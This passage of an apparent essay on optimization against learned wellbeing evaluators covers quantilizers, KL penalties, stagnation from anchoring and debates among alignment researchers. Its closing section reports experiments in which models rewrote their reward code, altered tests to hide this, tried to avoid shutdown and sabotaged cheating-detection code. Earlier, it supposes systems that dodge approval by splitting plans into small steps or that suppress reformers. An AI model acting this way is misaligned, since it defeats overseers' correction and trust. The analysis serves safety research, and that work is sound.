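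Good estimates of uncertainty are hard to get. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes an evaluator that returns a median and an interval, with a guarantee about how often the interval contains the right value. Such guarantees generally hold on average over cases similar to those used for calibration, so a search may well concentrate on the few intervals that are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods, says that the theory behind these estimates remains under-explored.

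In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use unfamiliarity as a sign of uncertainty. They train a small network to predict the evaluator's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the method subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the answer's score. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%.

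The researchers then applied the same network, trained only on that mathematics, to varied, harder reasoning problems. At n = 512, choosing by score alone got 1.7% right. Adding the penalty for unfamiliarity raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the score and choosing by familiarity alone raised it to 22.1%. Familiarity may be a useful guide even where the scores have become misleading.

But the search doesn't always have to stay close to the baseline. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found the answers an evaluator scored highest and trained it to lower their scores, while still requiring it to agree with the human comparisons. With best-of-n, this raised the share of machine-written summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning against the new evaluator, without a KL penalty, moved far from the baseline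 and still produced good summaries. The method's theoretical guarantee applies only to behaviour the human comparisons cover, so it offers little reassurance about entirely new ways of living.

### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it stays close to | What it guarantees | What an optimizer could still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative boundary | Known good examples and the usual ways of producing them | Nothing proven | Odd combinations inside the boundary, and differences the rule ignores |
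| Quantilizer | Options in the baseline | Expected harm at most 1/q times the baseline's | Harms common in the baseline, or that build up over many decisions |
| KL penalty | Actions that an imitator predicts | What the imitator rules out stays ruled out | Simple behaviour that the imitator can't rule out |
| Penalty on states visited | Situations that the baseline produces | A minimum true gain, if the correlation is known | Changes that the description of a state leaves out |
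| Cautious scores | Situations in which the evaluator is confident | Only as much as the uncertainty estimates justify | Confident mistakes |

Hollow lives, such as those with full daily routines but no real choices, are hard for these methods to detect. A boundary, a penalty on states or a cautious score will not catch what is missing if the records don't show it. The evaluator's uncertainty may even be very low, because the routines resemble those of thousands of good lives in its training data.

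A quantilizer has an advantage here because its guarantee covers harms that nobody recorded. If plans that secretly take away people's choices are rare enough in the baseline, a quantilizer will seldom pick one. But the quantilizer must draw from plans that people would really make. A system that draws from a learned imitation of those plans loses this protection if the imitation produces plans for secret control more often than people do.

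## The risk of stagnation from staying close

Developers who keep a system close to familiar ways of living also keep it away from unfamiliar ones, including the good ones. The system's *anchor* is whatever they keep it close to, whether that is a set of examples or a baseline distribution. The loss from using an anchor depends on how much better life could be than it has ever been.

If quality of life is normally distributed and the evaluator makes no mistakes, picking at random from the best 1% of lives gives an average quality about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than that of 99.6% of lives in the baseline. Picking from the best one in a million raises the average only to almost 5, while a quantilizer's limit on expected harm rises from 100 times the baseline's to a million times. A mild search therefore gets much of the improvement available within the baseline,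 but no search of the baseline can find a life better than the best one in it.

Many people would gladly accept this outcome, since everyone would live about as well as the luckiest 1% do now, but it may not be possible. Many of the best-off people in 1800 owed their comfort to servants or slaves, so not everybody could have lived as they did. Even the best lives can also lack things that do not exist yet. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died of an infected abscess in 1836, about a century before antibiotics were available.

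### An anchor set in 1800

In 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, and slavery was legal in much of the world. A system constrained to stay close to how people lived then would have treated both as normal. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current training methods can help make moral blind spots permanent, because they train on the preferences of labelers who have the blind spots of their time.

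What an anchor blocks depends on what it holds fixed. It might restrict the system to familiar conditions, such as how many children survive and who is free. It might instead restrict the system to familiar activities, such as nursing and voting, or to familiar ways of changing things, such as passing laws and testing treatments.

| Change since 1800 | Familiar conditions only | Familiar activities only | Familiar ways of changing things only |
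|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths fall from 40% to 4% | Blocked | Partly blocked (nursing allowed, antibiotics not) | Allowed |
| Parliaments abolish slavery | Blocked | Allowed, since many people already worked for wages | Allowed |
| Women vote | Blocked | Allowed, since some men already voted | Allowed |
| Surgeons use anaesthetics | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed, after trials |

The anchor in the last column looks best, but it allows any outcome that laws, trade and persuasion can eventually produce, including strange ones that the evaluator overrates. In 1800 it would also have allowed conquest, which was a familiar way of changing things. An anchor to conditions protects best against the evaluator's errors, but it would have blocked every reform in the table.

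A penalty for KL divergence can be just as restrictive if it applies to what happens to people. Raising one child's chance of survival from 60% to 96% adds about 0.36 nats of divergence. Doing the same for 1,000 children adds about 359 nats if their chances of survival are independent. The looser of the two limits in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with a simulated teacher was 20 nats, enough for about 55 children. Children often die in the same epidemics, so the true divergence for 1,000 children would be lower, but a reform still moves further from the baseline as it helps more people.

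The risk of stagnation also depends on whether the baseline is a record of the past or a forecast. Campaigns against the slave trade were well under way by 1800, so a good forecast at the time would have assigned abolition a fair probability, and a system anchored to that forecast could have helped bring it about. But a forecaster that has learned only from the past will probably underestimate the chance of unprecedented changes.

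### Quality against typicality

Katja Grace's 2022 AI Impacts essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, started an argument about how serious this loss is. One commenter objected that keeping a search near familiar examples works only because "you trade off quality for typicality". The trade-off does little harm when an image generator makes faces, because its training images include many faces. The commenter predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to make a good one. The commenter also argued that most good futures probably look strange to us now, so a system confined to typical futures would miss most of the good ones.

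Another commenter replied that being typical is part of being good. To write a good essay, a system should draw from the kinds of essay people write and narrow the choice to good ones, because searching only for a high essay score produces nonsense. A planner that keeps retraining on the futures it has imagined would also learn to do new things over time. A further reply rejected the idea that more restraint always makes results worse. Gao and colleagues' experiments support that reply, since the gold score peaked and then fell as the search continued.

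I think the objection is right about some kinds of novelty and wrong about others.

 

Image generators can draw an armchair shaped like an avocado because their training data contains pictures of both. Similarly, steam engines and wagons on rails both existed in 1800, so a system could have reached railways by combining them. It could not have reached antibiotics this way, because they depended on facts nobody knew yet.

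The results of progress are also less strange than its methods. A mother in 1800 would have found an incubator baffling, but not a healthy baby. A rule that only required each life to resemble some known good life would therefore have allowed the change to a world where nearly every child survives. It would also allow a system to send unhappy people away, because it applies only to the people who remain.

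Grace doubted that many slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, but one candidate in her essay was a system that sees how little people do to change things, concludes that they want the world kept much as it is, and "crushes any efforts to improve things". An anchor could have the same effect even if the system didn't misread people in this way. If a system loses points whenever the world leaves the baseline, whoever causes the change, it gains by stopping reformers. Developers could avoid this by restricting only the system's own actions, or by comparing the world with what would have happened without the system.

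### Whether a plateau would be a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe. He defines it as humanity surviving but never reaching technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A world that never moved beyond today's best lives would probably qualify.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One form is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but has little or no value. Lives on the plateau would be good by present standards, so the plateau would be a dystopia only compared with what people could have had. According to an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants from ones that some or most people want. If people's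 hopes adapt to what is available, stagnation could easily be the kind most people want.

*Democratising Risk* argues that whether a future without further progress is a catastrophe depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be, and that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a long future without industry. One critic replied that a future in which nearly half of all children die would be abhorrent. This is a strong objection to a world without industry, but a much weaker one to a plateau at the level of today's best lives.

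It also matters whether people could leave the plateau. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If people could leave but almost certainly never will, they keep their potential, but the expected value of their future has fallen.

The case for a plateau is strongest when people will eventually leave it. Suppose a future at today's best level is worth 1, a successful search for something better is worth 10, and a failed search is worth 0. If searching now succeeds half the time, it is worth 5 on average, which is more than staying put forever. But suppose that waiting for better evaluators raises the chance of success to 90%. Waiting is then worth 9 if people eventually search and 1 if they never do, so it is better than searching now if the chance that they eventually search is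 above 50%.

Ord's strategy follows a similar order. *What is existential security* quotes his three phases: reach "a place of safety", reflect at length on what future would be best, and only then pursue it. It also warns that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%, and for 5,000 years it is below 1%. A plateau therefore has to be extremely safe or fairly short.

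The loss from waiting is hard to estimate. Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity. The same reasoning applies to delay. If humanity will end on a fixed date, a century on the plateau means one less century of better life later. If humanity will instead end a set time after reaching some dangerous technology, waiting also postpones the end, so much less is lost.

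### Letting the anchor move

Developers could update the anchor as people live in new ways. An anchor set in 1800 and updated this way would have included free labour in places that once had slavery, and later women voting.

The danger is that the system's own choices also move the baseline. Suppose a system picks from the top 10% of its baseline, and the results become the next baseline. After ten rounds, if nothing else has changed the baseline, the system is picking from the top ten-billionth of the original. The limit on expected harm has risen from ten times the original baseline's expected harm to ten billion times, and the system still hasn't found anything new. Each step looks cautious, but together they amount to very strong optimization. New kinds of life have to come from people trying things the system did not select.

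That is difficult to arrange if the system influences everyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that AI systems learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn from the people they have influenced, until a population settles on false beliefs that are hard to change. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. The timing fits the hypothesis, but the drops could also have occurred because the releases changed who used the chatbot and what they used it for.

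*ProgressGym* treats the problem as one of learning how values change over time, and sets AI systems three kinds of task: tracking changing values, predicting moral progress, and managing the feedback between their own values and people's. A system that only tracked values would follow them whether they improved or declined. A system that predicted them could move ahead of current opinion, but if it acted on a wrong prediction, it might make that prediction come true. One safeguard would be to leave some communities outside the system's influence and compare their values with everyone else's, though few communities could stay isolated from a powerful system.

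Another option is to keep the anchor fixed and have the system ask people before it takes an unusual step. This would allow reforms that the anchor alone would block, but the result depends on whom the system asks. In 1800, a system that consulted the British Parliament about slavery would have heard from slave owners and not from slaves. A system could also avoid asking by dividing an unusual plan into ordinary steps. If it must ask about any step rarer than one in 1,000, it could take three independent steps that are each one in 500 without asking, although the combination is one in 125 million. People would need to review whole plans, and they could still be misled about the consequences.

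### Extending concepts to new cases

Stuart Armstrong wants systems to carry human concepts into unfamiliar situations, which he calls *concept extrapolation*. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". While the words match the faces, the system doesn't need to distinguish between them. Once it can change the words, it has to determine whether its reward was about the words or the faces. Armstrong wants it to detect that the two no longer match and produce several possible meanings of the reward.

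Unlabelled examples can help it find useful candidates. In another of his examples, each picture shows one digit above another, and in training the two always match. The label could refer to the top digit, the bottom one, or any curve in either. Unlabelled pictures in which the digits differ show that the top and bottom can vary separately.

Armstrong's favourite historical example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Extending people's principles has an advantage over copying their behaviour. Many people in 1800 professed equality while their countries practised slavery, and a system that extended the principle could have favoured abolition. But people in 1800 also believed in the right to property, which the United States Supreme Court extended in 1857 when it ruled that Congress could not ban slavery from federal territories. The extension of equality to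 votes for women seems obvious partly because we know it happened.

When several extensions are plausible, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose a system is unsure whether a good life means pleasure or real choice. If it simply adds the two, a life with 10 units of pleasure and 0.1 of choice scores 10.1, while a life with 4 of each scores 8. If it adds their natural logarithms, the first life scores 0 and the second about 2.8, so the balanced life ranks higher.

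Armstrong calls this combination a placeholder rather than a full method, and says it doesn't work well when the candidates directly oppose each other. He also believes a system trained on videos of happy people could find the intended goal, actual happy people, fairly easily once it had ruled out making more videos. He has not proved this, and he expects experiments to resolve more than theory will.

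The original danger returns if the system's list of candidates is incomplete. If the list includes pleasure, health and friendship but omits choice, a strong search could still select a future of contented routines in which nobody can refuse anything. Adding candidates makes such an omission less likely, but the system has to add them before the search reaches a future where they matter.

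## Whether a capable system would maximize an evaluator's score at all

Limits on search matter only if something selects strongly for a high score, which is the first premise of the smiling-faces argument. Some researchers doubt that capable systems will work that way. Such systems may resemble image generators, which produce ordinary faces without searching for an extreme one, or they may care about people directly and have no reason to seek a high score.

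### The dispute over generated faces

In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace compared human values with human faces. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but that a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist almost never makes such a mistake. She printed eight of its portraits without picking the best, and the worst she could remember seeing from the site was a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but she thought a system that learns from many examples was unlikely to make either mistake.

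Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The website's software came from training two networks together. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real photographs. Soares was asking what would happen if someone searched for the picture that such a discriminator rates highest. Even one of Grace's defenders expected the result to be horrifying, but pointed out that people don't generate pictures of faces that way.

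The two sides were talking about different tasks.

| Task | For faces | For human lives |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing good examples | Tell a face from other pictures | Tell a good life from a bad one |
| Producing typical examples | Draw a face like those in photographs | Propose a life like known good ones |
| Finding the highest score | Search all pictures for the one rated most face-like | Search all reachable worlds for the one rated best |

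Grace's portraits are strong evidence that networks can produce typical examples. They also suggest that a network can learn to recognize something complicated, at least in ordinary cases. But they aren't evidence about the highest score, because nobody searched for it. Soares's challenge is only about the highest score, so Grace and Soares could both be right.

Another commenter looked for the most face-like picture in a different way, by setting the generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value. This produced a normal face, but it was the generator's most central picture, not the one the discriminator scored highest. Even the most probable example isn't always typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses typically include about 60 heads, but the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row. Similarly, the essay that a language model rates most probable for its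 length may be one word repeated throughout.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that systems can imitate what they have examples of, but object that nobody has examples of superhuman performance. The obvious way to get such performance is to search for whatever the discriminator rates highest, and current discriminators fail under that search. A generator trained on examples of good lives would therefore have the same limit as any method that stays close to known examples.

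Developers could combine the two approaches. Some image generators start with a model of realistic pictures and use a second model to push each picture towards a requested subject. One of Grace's defenders suggested planning the same way, with realistic futures in place of realistic pictures. The defender acknowledged that in existing planners of this kind, pushing harder produces higher-scoring but less realistic plans. Developers would therefore have to decide how hard to push, much as they now choose the penalty for leaving a baseline.

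It is also much easier to tell whether a picture shows a face, which anyone can do at a glance, than whether a plan for a city would be good for the people in it. Mistakes with faces also do less harm, since a visitor who gets a distorted portrait can reload the page.

Soares's challenge may not stand forever, because developers can train recognizers to resist search. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv and colleagues looked for changes to photographs that would still alter the answers of image classifiers trained this way. They allowed changes of up to 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. These changes also altered the answers of people who saw the photographs for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same size did not.

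The search had apparently begun to find pictures that really look like something else. With enough of this training, the highest-scoring face might look human. But the result is also worrying, because fairly small changes fooled the classifiers and people in the same direction. If a wellbeing evaluator became this similar to its human judges, the states that fooled it might also fool them.

### How much search a hard task needs

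In the same essay for AI Impacts, Grace questioned whether developers would want a system that maximizes. Real systems only approximate maximization, some much more loosely than others. She imagined a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could reliably tidy a house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so. Grace also argued that if maximizers are as hard to control as pessimists believe, customers have a reason to buy something milder. Employers, for instance, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

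A common reply is that inconsistent systems will notice their inconsistencies and gradually turn themselves into maximizers. Grace gave a small counterexample, in which a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. She suspected that such failed corrections are rarer than successful ones, but the example shows that correcting inconsistencies doesn't guarantee that a system becomes a maximizer.

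Jenner and Treutlein think what a system is called matters less than how difficult its task is. A mild system can drive a car across town. But any system that reliably does something humanity can't yet do, such as preventing every disease, must find methods that people haven't found. They believe that most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI that places political advertisements well enough to win an election may no longer be good enough once the other party has one.

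This is a good argument that people will build systems that search widely, but it doesn't show that the systems will search for a high score on a learned measure of wellbeing. A system looking for a vaccine has to find something new, but researchers can check in a clinical trial whether the vaccine prevents the disease. Many large improvements in people's lives can be checked directly like this, and some, such as clean water, need hardly any search. The danger is greater if developers ask for the best possible lives and let the evaluator's scores define what that means.

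### Caring about people instead of scores

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a different objection in two essays, the first written with Garrett Baker in 2022. He agreed that a system seeking high marks from an evaluator would find the evaluator's errors. But he thought developers should build a system that doesn't seek high marks, instead of trying to build an evaluator with no errors.

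Imagine two parents who each visit several schools, rate them, and choose one. The first wants the child to get a good education, while the second only wants to choose the school that ends up with the highest rating. They behave alike at first, because good schools usually impress visitors. Then both learn that one school hires actors to play enthusiastic pupils on open days. The first parent visits on an ordinary day instead, because a false impression could lead to a worse school. The second goes to the open day, and would also take a pill before the visit if it made every school seem wonderful.

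Turner's criticism applies to systems like the second parent, for which the evaluator's output is the main or only aim. Such a system can predict how the evaluator would score each plan and choose one it would misjudge, without tampering with anything. Turner thought this would happen even with simple goals, such as making diamonds, petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe. He concluded that the problem comes from the design rather than from the complexity of human values.

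Turner uses *values* to mean influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. They don't have to be exact. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. A system that can think about its own thinking will also try not to deceive itself, because doing so would get it less of what it cares about. The first parent's judgement doesn't have to be very reliable, because the parent is trying to correct its errors rather than exploit them.

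Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a capable system's plans are strongly selected whichever design it has, so developers still have to explain why the selection favours good outcomes. Instilling the caring can also go wrong. Suppose the first parent was taught to care about education by being praised whenever the child did well in exams. The parent might come to care about exam results instead. This parent would still avoid the open day and check that the school's published results were genuine, but would then choose a school that drills its pupils all day, so the child would get a worse education even though nothing had fooled the parent.

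Shah gave the example of a system meant to value diamonds. Its trainers might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz. Turner objected that imperfect values are often good enough. Even if seeing a particular QR code would activate a strange, normally inactive value in him, he argued, his life would probably turn out much the same. Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect and said he would be fairly happy with an AI that had his own present values. He was concerned about a system whose values are aimed at the wrong thing.

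They also disagreed about whether considering only a few plans makes a system safer. Turner noted that people usually choose among a few options, so their errors of judgement rarely do much damage. Shah answered that the risk depends on how those options were selected. Suppose one school in 1,000 is a fraud that impresses visitors more than any honest school. A parent who visits five schools at random has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a fraud. But if an agency first picks the five most impressive of 5,000 schools, there is a 99% chance that the list includes a fraud.

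One defender of Turner's view argued that developers face two problems with a system that seeks high marks, giving it the right aim and building an evaluator it can't exploit, but only the first with a system that cares about the outcome itself. Shah thought both problems came from the difficulty of judging a system's plans, because developers who can't judge plans accurately will reward some bad ones in training and so instil the wrong values. The defender conceded that the advantage of a system that cares about the outcome wasn't obvious, but still found that design more promising. Both hoped developers would learn to read a system's reasons for choosing a plan, which might reveal a bad plan even when its consequences were too complicated to predict.

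Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of options. A better evaluator could consider how a plan works as well as where it leads, and mark down any plan that begins with taking a pill before the visit, however good the school would then seem. Byrnes also argued that putting the values inside the system only hides the conflict. If the developer and the AI have different ideas of what a diamond is, the AI may find a way to make diamonds that it considers brilliant but the developer considers an exploit.

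After they had talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He said he did not object to a system that merely uses an evaluator. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but his goal is to have fun, not to produce a high estimate of fun.

Turner's distinction helps with some of the failures described earlier but not others. A care-home system that cared about its residents would have no reason to play old footage to the cameras, and it might even warn people that the evaluator was easy to fool. But if it had learned to care only about contentment, it might sedate the residents, even though it sincerely wanted them to be content and checked carefully that they were.

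### What current training selects for

Turner's criticism is about what a finished system wants, and he explicitly set aside the use of evaluators in training. Evaluators already score chatbots' answers during training, and they do so again if developers use best-of-n to choose among answers. Neither process requires the chatbot to want a high score, or even to know that it is being scored. The model that learned to answer every problem with "Solution" may have had no aim beyond producing the kind of text that training had reinforced.

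The first premise can therefore be true even if no system aims for a high score. A system's aim still affects how widely the damage spreads, because a system that has only learned bad habits repeats the errors that training rewarded, while one that aims for a high score will look for new errors in each new setting. Researchers have tested whether training on flawed rewards can turn the first kind of system into the second.

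In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, from flattering users about their politics to marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training. The chatbot rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A version trained only to be helpful never rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts. The rate of about 0.14% was low, but at that rate a system with 10,000 such opportunities would take about 14 of them.

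In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function in a way that exploits the grading method. They then trained several models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate the examples. The models went on to cheat in new settings. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when they could choose, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down. Because the models learned from examples of cheating, the experiment shows that learned cheating can spread to new settings, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

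Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training. They took a model that had read documents describing ways to cheat and trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its products. They chose tasks on which cheating was possible, and the model learned to cheat. It then behaved badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

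Sabotage of that kind earned the model no reward, so reward-seeking is at best an incomplete explanation. The model seems to have learned a broader tendency to misbehave. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A flawed reward may therefore produce a narrow habit, a search for high scores or something worse, depending on details of training that developers can partly control.

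Behaviour outside the laboratory is also mixed. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face seemed to be pursuing a score rather than acting out of habit, but the newest models reportedly cheat less than earlier ones.
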